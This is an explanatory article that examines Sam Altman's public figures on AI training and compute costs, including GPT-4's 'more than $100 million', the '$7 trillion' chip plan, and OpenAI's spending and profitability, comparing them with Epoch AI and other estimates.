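# Sam Altman's public figures on model training and compute costs

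## What a cost figure can count, and who stated it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has publicly given several dollar figures, from "more than $100 million" to train the model GPT-4 to about $1.4 trillion for data centers. Journalists and researchers use these remarks as data because OpenAI publishes so little else. When the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the number of chips it needed, as Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told Kahn that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become a reason for secrecy as models grew more capable. A passing remark by the chief executive can be some of the best evidence available when outsiders lack the number of chips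 and the length of the training run, which would let them make a fair estimate of the cost.

A model like GPT-4 is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, using huge amounts of text, until the model predicts text well. Thousands of specialized chips, mostly Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), work on this together for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, which Fortune (2025) distinguished from "merely building AI models." Both take compute, meaning the computing work or the chips and data centers that do it, so a figure for "compute" may cover training, inference or both. Rented compute is priced per chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours.

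The final training run is the single run that produces the released model. Small trial models, failed attempts and other experiments come before it, and many published costs leave them out.

### Kinds of cost

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, including each chip's share of servers and networking, and trains a model on them for 90 days. The same chips rent for $2 an hour. These invented numbers are enough to calculate six different costs for the same model.

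| Kind of figure | What it covers | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | Up-front price of all the hardware | 10,000 × $30,000 | $300 million |
| Amortized cost | Hardware value used up in the final training run | $300 million × 7.95% | $24 million |
| Rental cost | The final run's chip-hours at a cloud company's price | 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours, × $2 | $43 million |
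| Amortized cost with experiments | Hardware value used up in the final run and everything before it | $23.8 million × 2.2 | $52 million |
| Rental cost with experiments | All those chip-hours at the cloud price | $43.2 million × 2.2 | $95 million |
| Full development cost | Amortized compute with experiments, energy and research staff | $52 million ÷ 0.64, or ÷ 0.47 | About $80 million to $110 million |

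The amortized cost is so far below the purchase price because the company still has its chips when the run ends, and can use them for the next model or for inference. The chips have lost some of their value, mainly because better ones have come out in the meantime. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Stanford and the research group Epoch AI, sets this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate a chip loses about 8 percent of its value in 90 days and about 28 percent in a year. A shorter run widens the gap. If the same chips had been used for only 30 days, the amortized cost would be $8 million and the acquisition cost would still be $300 million. The amortized figures here leave out electricity, which would add a little.

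Renting costs more than owning in this example, as it usually does in practice. When Cottier and colleagues compared the two methods, estimates from cloud prices were on average about twice as high as amortized ones. They expected the cloud method to overstate what the leading companies pay, since those companies mostly own their hardware or have private rental deals. When the researchers asked cloud companies for custom quotes, some were well below the list price.

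The multiplier of 2.2 for experiments is the least certain number in the table. It is the median of a range from 1.2 to 4, and the evidence comes from a handful of models. The developers of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, put their total at roughly twice the cost of the largest run. For BLOOM, which a large research collaboration built in the open, smaller versions took about 63 percent of the compute, so the total was about 2.7 times the final run. Across the whole range, the invented model's amortized compute could cost anywhere from $29 million to $95 million.

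Research staff are also a large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models and found that hardware made up 47 to 64 percent, energy 2 to 6 percent, and staff pay, including equity, most of the rest. The last row of the table applies those hardware percentages to the invented model.

$24 million and $300 million are both correct figures for what this model cost, though the second is more than twelve times the first. The acquisition cost is more useful for estimating how much money a newcomer would need to raise. An amortized figure, preferably one that includes experiments and staff, is better for judging whether a model earns back what went into it. A chief executive who gives a single number on stage rarely specifies which kind it is.

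Other figures, such as yearly spending, cover a whole company and don't isolate the cost of a particular model. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to the Financial Times report that Stan (2026) summarized in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Such a total includes everything the company pays for, from salaries to inference. Some yearly figures cover only compute, but they still combine the cost of developing new models with the cost of running old ones.

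The largest numbers are commitments, meaning planned or contracted spending over several years, which may be binding, conditional or funded by partners. For example, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI plans to build infrastructure of tomorrow* (2025) covered Altman's $1.4 trillion commitment for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. Most of the money in such a figure has not been spent when the figure is reported, and some of it may never be.

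### Who stated the figure

Checking any of these numbers starts with finding out who stated it. Sources differ in how sure a reader can be of the speaker's exact words, and in what the speaker risks by being wrong.

Altman's posts and essays show his exact wording, though he often writes them to win support for a plan. A recorded interview is nearly as good, and it has the advantage of preserving the question. Readers can't interpret "It cost more than that" without knowing what "that" refers to. Transcripts can contain errors, so a claim that depends on a single word requires the recording. A journalist's report of an event gives only the remarks the journalist selected, sometimes with the question paraphrased or missing. Altman's April 2023 remark at MIT about the cost of GPT-4 spread largely through such reports.

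An anonymously sourced report is weaker still, because readers cannot judge its sources and may have only a number and a phrase like "familiar with the matter" to go on. The report may still be true, but the figure is the unnamed source's and not Altman's, even when the headline names him.

Company documents and sworn testimony are more formal, and a false statement in either can have legal consequences. Outsiders mostly know internal documents through the press. An investor presentation of July 2026 put OpenAI's compute bill at $856 billion, and the public learned of it from articles such as Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Testimony is easier to check because it happens in open court. In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year,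 up from roughly $30 million in 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). The 2017 figure is more reliable because it describes the past. The 2026 figure was a forecast made with almost eight months of the year left, so it could turn out to be wrong even though Brockman gave it under oath.

Figures from different grades of source often appear together. The Standard's *OpenAI projects US50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says* (2026) reports the $50 billion that Brockman gave in testimony a few lines above a target of $600 billion through 2030, which Reuters got from one unnamed source. A reader who copies only the two numbers into a spreadsheet loses the difference in sourcing.

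### The "$7 trillion" chip plan

The largest figure associated with Altman, $7 trillion, is also one of the most weakly sourced. On February 8, 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's capacity to make chips. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips* reproduced the opening of the article, which cited "people familiar with the matter" for a cost of several trillion dollars. One of those people said the project "could require raising" as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

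Nobody gave the figure on the record. OpenAI's statement to the Journal, which appeared in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking 'trillions' to boost chip manufacturing for AI*, mentioned "productive discussions" but no amount. Altman had written on X shortly before that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centers than people were planning to build. The post, as quoted in Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race*, included no dollar figure either.

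News reports dropped the qualifications over the next few days. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman in talks to raise funds for chips, AI initiative* (2024) attributed the range to "people familiar with the matter," turning one source into several. On February 10 Fortune (2024) still credited the Journal's unnamed sources but changed "could require" to "wants." Two days later another Fortune article (2024) opened by stating that Altman "wants to raise up to $7 trillion," omitting the lower end of the range, and mentioned the Journal and its sources only in the next paragraph.

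The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips*, published the week after the Journal's report, gave a different account of the number. It reported that Altman had privately told people the figure was the total that all participants in such a venture would need to invest over a period of years, including real estate and power for data centers as well as chip manufacturing. This report is also anonymously sourced, but it describes the figure as a worldwide investment need rather than a fundraising target for OpenAI.

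Altman's first public answer about the $7 trillion was evasive. At an Intel conference on February 21, where he shared the stage with Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, he said "the kernel of truth" was that the world would need a lot more AI compute, and that "we are not in a place where we have numbers yet" (Liedtke, 2024, *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*).

Altman replied more directly in March 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, at one hour and nine minutes, Fridman said, "You tweeted about needing $7 trillion," and Altman answered, "I did not tweet about that." Altman also denied ever having said "We're raising $7 trillion," and agreed when Fridman asked whether that was somebody else. Fridman then recalled a post in which Altman had joked about making it eight, and Altman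 replied, "I meme once there's misinformation out in the world." So Altman did post about a number of trillions, as a joke about other people's reports. In the rest of the answer, he explains why he expects demand for compute to grow and describes energy as the hardest part of supplying it, but gives no dollar figure.

Altman rejected a tweet and a sentence about raising money, but he did not deny having used the $7 trillion figure in private. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that he had, citing two people briefed on a meeting at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. They said Altman told TSMC's executives that it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 chip plants and additional data centers. The Oman Observer also ran the article, as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI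 spokesperson, replied that the company had never considered "multitrillion-dollar projects," but acknowledged that the whole world's AI infrastructure could cost trillions over several decades. *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024) presented both the Times's new sourcing and OpenAI's denial without resolving the dispute.

The Times put the cost of a chip plant at up to $43 billion, so 36 of them would cost about $1.5 trillion at most. More than three quarters of the $7 trillion must therefore have been for something other than chip factories, which fits The Information's account that the total included power and data centers. The $7 trillion is also about a thousand times the roughly $7 billion a year that OpenAI was then spending, according to the Times.

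Altman most likely used the $7 trillion figure in private, as an estimate of what many companies and governments together would have to invest, and never announced it as a sum OpenAI was raising. This conclusion rests on anonymous sources cited by three publications, and some of those sources may be the same people. Anyone who cites the figure should credit it to the Journal's unnamed source, or to the two people who described the TSMC meeting, and add that Altman denied saying OpenAI was raising that amount.

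## GPT-4: checking "more than $100 million"

Altman's best-known cost figure comes from an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a month after the release of GPT-4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) dates the event to April 13, 2023, and The Decoder's *Large language models* gives its name as Imagination in Action. People were already speculating that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. Kundu's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that when someone asked Altman about that number, he said GPT-4 had cost more and did not elaborate.

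The $100 million figure therefore came from someone else, and Altman said only that it was too low. He did not explain what he counted as the cost of training.

Later reports left out parts of this exchange. Five days after the event, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, wrote that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million," although Altman had just said that figure was too low. A year later, Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, more carefully wrote that Altman had "vaguely pegged" the cost at more than $100 million. According to Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), Altman "mentioned" a cost of over $100 million, which sounds as if he had brought up the number himself.

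VentureBeat reported that Altman also predicted at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending. He was talking about parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and he compared the industry's interest in parameter counts to the race for faster chips in the 1990s and 2000s. VentureBeat attributed the change mainly to cost, but acknowledged that Altman had not cited cost directly. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the rival Cohere, told VentureBeat that developers may have made models larger than necessary.

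Cottier and colleagues approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. By this formula, a company that keeps its model the same size but doubles the training text doubles the compute, so the prediction does not mean that training would get cheaper.

### Epoch AI's three methods

Cottier and colleagues made three estimates of GPT-4's cost. The first is the amortized cost of the final training run.

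Cottier and colleagues first estimate the cost of the hardware. GPT-4's developers probably used the A100, an Nvidia chip that sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying that price by 1.66 to include the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to include the network that connects the servers, gives a cost of about $30,600 per chip.

Next they work out what the hardware was still worth when training began:

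*V = P ÷ 10^(r × t)*

Here *P* is the purchase price per chip, *t* is the number of years between the hardware becoming available and the start of training, and *r* is the depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year.

The last step is to calculate how much of that value the training run used up:

*Cost ≈ V × (H ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10*

*H* is the number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The term *r* × ln 10 equals about 0.32, so under this formula a chip loses roughly 32 percent of its starting value in a year of use. The exact figure is 28 percent. The formula overstates the loss because it treats a curve as a straight line, but the difference is tiny for a run of a few months. Cottier and colleagues accept this inaccuracy because outsiders can estimate chip-hours more easily than the number of chips or the length of the run, by dividing the total compute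 by the speed at which the chips actually worked. Cottier and colleagues then add the cost of electricity.

The result for GPT-4 is $40 million, and the estimated price of buying all the hardware is $800 million. A rough calculation gets from the second figure to the first. $800 million buys about 26,000 A100 chips at $30,600 each. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery, and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run lasted 90 days, it began about 1.75 years after the chips became available, when the cluster was worth 57 percent of its price, or $455 million. The cluster then lost about $400,000 in value each day, or $36 million over the run. Electricity averages 9 percent of the total across the models in the study, and including that share brings the total to $40 million.

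The second method estimates the rental cost. The researchers looked for the price of the same chip at the developer's most likely cloud provider (Microsoft, for OpenAI) around the time the developer would have needed it. By default they used the rate for a three-year commitment, which they judged closest to what a large customer would pay.

The Stanford AI Index published the result for GPT-4 as $78,352,034. The method is far too imprecise to justify eight digits, so "about $78 million" is a better way to quote it. Under the assumptions of the reconstruction above, the run took 56 million chip-hours, which puts this estimate at about $1.40 per chip-hour, compared with about $0.70 for the amortized cost. The estimate isn't an independent check on the $40 million amortized cost, because Epoch AI's researchers produced both.

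The choice of method can change which model looks more expensive. Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million by rental price, more than twice as much as GPT-4, but $30 million by amortized cost, less than GPT-4. Google designs its own chips, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that it pays only about $5,000 for each.

The third method estimates the full development cost. With experiments included, GPT-4's amortized hardware cost rises to $90 million. To estimate staff costs, the researchers started with the 284 contributors listed in OpenAI's technical report. Their median assumptions were that each contributor spent 20 percent of a full-time job on GPT-4 and that a full-time employee cost $330,000 a year, including equity. That comes to about 57 full-time employees, or $19 million a year.

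If hardware's share was between 47 and 64 percent, GPT-4's total was between about $140 million ($90 million ÷ 0.64) and $190 million ($90 million ÷ 0.47). The lower half of that range is more likely, because the 47 percent is probably Gemini Ultra's hardware share. Gemini Ultra had the largest staff share, 49 percent, of the four models that the researchers examined this way. Without equity, hardware's share rises to between 61 and 76 percent, and GPT-4's total falls to between about $120 million and $150 million.

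Epoch AI does not seem to have changed its GPT-4 estimate since. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) first summarized the results in June 2024, with a slightly different hardware share of 47 to 67 percent. The researchers revised their paper in December 2024 or later, and that version has the $40 million figure. Our World in Data's page for *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) was still using the June 2024 data in September 2025.

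A more recent chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier* uses the same amortized measure and draws on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. It puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which is consistent with the GPT-4 estimate remaining at $40 million.

### How wrong the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent uncertainty range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for amortized costs like GPT-4's, which for the $40 million means a range of $12 million to $160 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chip price, which they think they know to within a factor of two, and the number of chip-hours, which they think they know to within a factor of three. The depreciation rate matters less. Raising it from 0.14 to 0.30, an extreme case, increased costs by 30 percent on average.

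The amortized cost of the final run would exceed $100 million only if the estimate were too low by a factor of more than 2.5. If the errors are roughly log-normal, like most of the inputs in the researchers' simulation, the chance of that is about one in seven. The acquisition cost is more certain. Its range is 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion, which is well above $100 million.

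The researchers also tested their methods on BLOOM and OPT-175B, two models with known costs. The whole BLOOM project cost about $3 million, and the final run used 37 percent of its energy, so that run cost around $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million, which was too high, and the amortized method gave $0.8 million to $0.9 million, which was somewhat too low.

Meta's developers recorded 793.5 hours of training for OPT-175B at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million was 25 percent too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65 percent too low. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the cluster cost more per hour than they had estimated from the number of chips, or that the $2,500 figure was only approximate. A flat hourly charge may also be closer to a rental price than to depreciation, in which case the amortized method was estimating a different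 kind of cost.

The amortized estimate was too low both times. Two small models are weak evidence about a run that cost at least twenty times as much. But if the GPT-4 estimates were as far off as those for OPT-175B, the rental cost would be about $103 million and the amortized cost about $113 million.

The method also leaves out some costs, including data center buildings, loan interest and training data acquisition, which again makes the estimates more likely to be low than high.

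### Estimates from SemiAnalysis and Yafah Edelman

In July 2023 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a detailed account of how OpenAI built GPT-4. The details were for paying subscribers but soon leaked. They included a training cost of about $63 million, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). The Decoder describes this as the cost of computing power for the length of the run, so it is best compared with the AI Index's $78 million. It works out to about $1.10 per chip-hour over 56 million chip-hours.

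Patel and Wong considered training costs "irrelevant" for companies of this size. They argued that serving a model to users costs several times more than training it, and that serving costs would limit the growth of models before training costs did.

In 2023, the researcher Yafah Edelman estimated that a company has to spend much more, about $500 million, before it has a model like GPT-4. This figure includes the full purchase price of the hardware, plus salaries, energy and other running costs during development. Renting the chips for the final run would have cost only about $60 million by Edelman's account, but a company can get such low prices only by committing to rent for years. Edelman compares these contracts to mortgages, since the customer ends up paying for most of the hardware's useful life.

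The $500 million figure is based mainly on a leaked projection of OpenAI's expenses for 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. The company expected to spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, a total of $505 million. As a check, Edelman assumed 25,000 chips at $15,000 each, or $375 million, and estimated that chips make up about 70 percent of a cluster's price. That implies a hardware cost of a little over $500 million.

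Cottier and colleagues assume almost the same number of chips but arrive at $800 million, because they put the chips at only about half the price of the cluster. Neither side had OpenAI's invoices, and the chips' actual share depends on how OpenAI and Microsoft designed the cluster.

There are two main objections to treating $500 million as the cost of GPT-4. The leaked projection covered the whole company, including work on other models. The chips were also still useful after the run ended, so charging their full price to one model makes everything that later runs on them look almost free. Edelman considered subtracting the chips' resale value but decided against it, without much confidence, because that value is hard to predict and depends on whether AI models turn out to be profitable. The $500 million is a reasonable estimate of the money a newcomer would have needed in 2022, but a poor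 estimate of the resources GPT-4 used.

### What Altman could have meant

The table compares these estimates with Altman's answer. The row for renting compute over the whole development shows the two rental estimates multiplied by 2.2, the median allowance for experiments.

| What "cost" could mean | Estimate for GPT-4 | How far the estimate must rise to reach $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the final run | $40 million | 2.5 times |
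| Rental cost of the final run | $63 million to $78 million | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Amortized hardware, whole development | $90 million | 1.1 times |
| Rental cost, whole development | $140 million to $170 million | Already above |
| Full development cost, with staff | $140 million to $190 million | Already above |
| Total outlay, including buying the hardware | $500 million to $800 million | Already above |

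Altman is least likely to have meant the amortized cost of the final run. Epoch AI's estimate would have to be far off, and it would be an odd way for Altman to think about the cost. OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's cloud, so it would have been billed for computing time, while Microsoft recorded the depreciation of the chips.

Altman could well have meant the rental cost of the final run. Both estimates are below $100 million, but not by much, and nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows what Microsoft charged. About 40 cents more per chip-hour would raise the AI Index's figure above $100 million.

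The total development cost of GPT-4 fits Altman's answer without any correction, and a chief executive would probably remember that kind of total. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman said at the same event that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. Work on the model during those months would count toward its development cost but not the cost of its final training run. Cottier and colleagues likewise conclude that total development costs at the frontier are "already over $100 million," although they don't cite Altman.

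The hardware's purchase price of $800 million is also consistent with "more than $100 million." But Microsoft provided the hardware, and OpenAI could keep using it for other work. If Altman meant the purchase price, his answer was true but greatly understated it.

The best guess is that Altman meant either everything OpenAI spent on developing GPT-4 or its computing bill for the final training run, but the available evidence doesn't show which. His answer is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of $40 million because the two probably measure different things.

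"More than $100 million" is only a lower bound. The true figure could be $101 million or several times that, and the round number came from the question Altman was asked. A careful citation would say that Altman, when asked in April 2023 about a $100 million training cost for GPT-4, answered that it was more.

The distinction matters most to people who use GPT-4 as the starting point for a trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs was growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, starting from $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would reach $1 billion in late 2026. Starting from Altman's $100 million moves that date a year earlier, only because it mixes two kinds of cost.

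## After GPT-4: later models and yearly compute spending

Altman does not appear to have stated a dollar figure for any single model since GPT-4. He gives many interviews, so a passing mention could have been missed, but no figure for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-6 is widely known.

Altman came closest to giving a training cost for a later model in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. He called it "a giant, expensive model" in a post on X, quoted in Keegan's *OpenAI's Altman*. He may have meant the cost of running the model rather than training it. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*, he said in the same announcement that OpenAI needed tens of thousands more GPUs before it could offer the model to more users. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that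 the company did not disclose GPT-4.5's size.

Greg Brockman said in an interview that OpenAI trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a short item on a Chinese games site. The chip count alone is not enough to work out a cost. If 100,000 chips ran for 100 days and rented for $3 an hour each, the run would have cost $720 million, but the duration and the rental price are invented.

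### Estimating the cost of GPT-4.5

Epoch AI has estimated all three inputs for GPT-4.5. It based the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and the dates suggest a training run from about May to September 2024. The chips were H100s, the generation after the A100s that probably trained GPT-4. Epoch AI gives each input as a range, with a 10 percent chance that the true value is below the range and a 10 percent chance that it is above.

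| Input | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost (chips × days × 24 × price) | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits quantities like these, where an estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it.

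The range from $130 million to $1.2 billion is wider than the evidence warrants. The cost falls to $130 million only if the cluster was small, the run was short and the chips were cheap, and Epoch AI's central guesses are unlikely to have been too high for all three. If the inputs are independent and roughly log-normal, the chance of a cost below $130 million is between 1 and 2 percent, rather than 10 percent. The correct way to combine the uncertainties is to add their squares on a logarithmic scale and take the square root, which gives an 80 percent range of about $200 million to $750 million. The real range could be narrower still, because a bigger cluster would have finished the same work sooner.

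This is a rental cost for the final training run. The same kind of estimate gives $63 million to $78 million for GPT-4, so by this measure GPT-4.5 cost five or six times as much. Dividing $390 million by GPT-4's amortized cost would give a factor of almost ten, but much of that would come from mixing two methods.

In one of its more recent estimates for a named model, Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 246 million H100-hours. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. A second calculation, based on chip depreciation plus the cost of power, also gives $490 million. This agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right, because both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which is based on statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

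The tenfold rise since GPT-4 in Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database equals roughly a doubling each year, somewhat slower than the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found. But the database covers only some models, and could easily be missing a more expensive training run.

### What the rest of the compute was for

In 2024, the year OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, the company spent about $6.8 billion on compute. Epoch AI divides this into $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for inference, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents included forecasts for the last three months of the year.

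The reports gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, bringing the total to $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released from that work cost about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion. These models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Sora Turbo and the first version of o3. The share would be 8 percent if OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, and 12 percent if the $1 billion was the amount for 2024.

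The other nine-tenths went to experiments, basic research, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs made up about 7 percent of OpenAI's entire compute bill that year.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 percent of that compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The companies spent $141 million and $216 million respectively, far less than OpenAI, but their numbers come from listing documents rather than leaks. Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs.

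These shares are hard to reconcile with the multiplier of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for experiments, since a final run that takes 9.6 percent of research compute implies a multiplier of about ten. The multipliers differ partly because Cottier and colleagues wanted to count the experiments behind a particular model, while Denain and Wu counted everything, including work toward later models. For GPT-4.5, a multiplier of 2.2 gives a development compute cost of about $0.9 billion, and a multiplier of ten gives $4 billion. The $4 billion figure is surely too high for one model, as it would use up most of OpenAI's research compute for the year. The $0.9 billion figure may be too low, and there is no clear way to divide shared research between models.

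### Was OpenAI profitable without training?

In August 2025, a week after the release of GPT-5, Altman had dinner with a group of reporters in San Francisco. Axios quotes him as saying, "We're profitable on inference." He added that OpenAI would be "a very profitable company" if it didn't pay for training.

The first statement means that customers pay more than it costs to run the models for them. The second is much stronger, because revenue would also have to cover salaries, marketing, offices and every other cost except training.

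The best evidence is a set of audited accounts that leaked in June 2026. The journalist Ed Zitron published the main categories in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified the documents. The last row of the table excludes all research and development, a broader category than training, so it errs in Altman's favor.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
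|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Operating loss without research and development | $1.0 billion | $1.7 billion |

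(The accounts also contain a much larger net loss for 2025, $38.5 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) attributes much of it to a one-time accounting adjustment after OpenAI became a for-profit company, so it is no help here.)

The figures support Altman's first statement. In 2024, OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion was about twice the $1.8 billion it reportedly spent on inference. In 2025, revenue exceeded the cost of revenue, which should include most inference costs, by $5.6 billion, or 43 percent of revenue.

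That margin may be too high, because most people use ChatGPT for free and the cost of serving them may not be fully counted. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, cite reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which only about $4.5 billion was for paying users. They suspect that the company records much of the rest as marketing. Zitron's breakdown does not fit this well, since just $527 million of the marketing expense went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. But even if $4 billion of marketing was inference for free users and were counted in the cost of revenue, about $1.6 billion of gross profit would remain. Sevilla and colleagues estimate a margin of about 30 percent for the last months of 2025, with free users included.

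The second statement is wrong, because OpenAI would still have lost money in both years with all research and development spending removed. The cost of serving free users is included in that calculation whether it is classed as marketing or as a cost of revenue. Removing only training costs leaves a larger loss. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training. Without that payment, the operating loss would still have been $10.3 billion.

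Altman's best defense is that some of the remaining costs have little to do with whether AI models are profitable. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue under an old investment deal, or about $2.6 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out of their margins because it divides the proceeds between two companies. If the accounts include it as an expense, then excluding both it and research would give OpenAI a profit of about $0.9 billion, or 7 percent of revenue. Marketing costs also tend to grow more slowly than sales, so a young company's margin should improve. That makes the claim reasonable as a forecast, but "very profitable" was an exaggeration in 2025.

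The most serious objection is that OpenAI can't stop training without losing its customers, which makes training closer to a running cost than to an investment it could pause. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months of GPT-5's release. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's products brought in $6 billion over those four months and cost $4 billion to run, leaving $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch.

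Altman partly conceded this at the dinner, saying, "We will be always training the next thing." He added that OpenAI could probably be profitable and stay ahead if it needed to, but nothing in the accounts supports that claim.

The figures also changed a lot within a few months. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $22 billion that year and make $13 billion in sales, according to documents Fortune (2025) described that November. The sales forecast was almost exactly right, but the accounts show $34 billion of costs. Some of the gap could be the roughly $6 billion in stock that employees received, which a forecast of cash spending would omit.

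### Burning $50 billion and spending $50 billion

In the spring of 2024, Altman told an audience at Stanford University that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as the company eventually created far more value than that for society and could "figure out a way to pay the bills" (transcript in Stanford eCorner, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*, 2024).

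None of the three amounts was a forecast, and the smallest probably came from the interviewer. In the transcript, the interviewer says that OpenAI "earned $520 million of cash last year." The word was almost certainly "burned," because the interviewer then asks whether this worries Altman. Altman seems to have rounded that number to get the smallest amount, then multiplied by ten to get each of the other two.

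Two years later, Brockman testified that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. This matched the figure in Altman's most extreme case, but Altman was talking about cash burn, which is the part of a company's spending that its income doesn't cover. The headline of *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost* (Hetzner, 2024) had already blurred this difference by replacing "burn" with "spends."

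OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 should be much lower than its $50 billion compute bill. *OpenAI, adding it up*, from the advisory newsletter capefearadvisors, projects burn of $25 billion to $27 billion in 2026 and $57 billion to $63 billion in 2027. By that projection, which is weakly sourced, burn would pass Altman's highest number a year after Brockman's testimony. The July 2026 presentation that Stan reported also puts burn well below compute spending over a longer period, at $278 billion compared with $856 billion.

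Brockman's $50 billion is roughly triple OpenAI's compute budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 analysis by You, gives the same growth rate for OpenAI, three times a year. Yearly compute spending has therefore been growing faster than the cost of the most expensive known training run, so a per-model figure covers a smaller share of the total each year. A run as expensive as Grok 4's would be about 1 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026.

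### The price of a given level of AI

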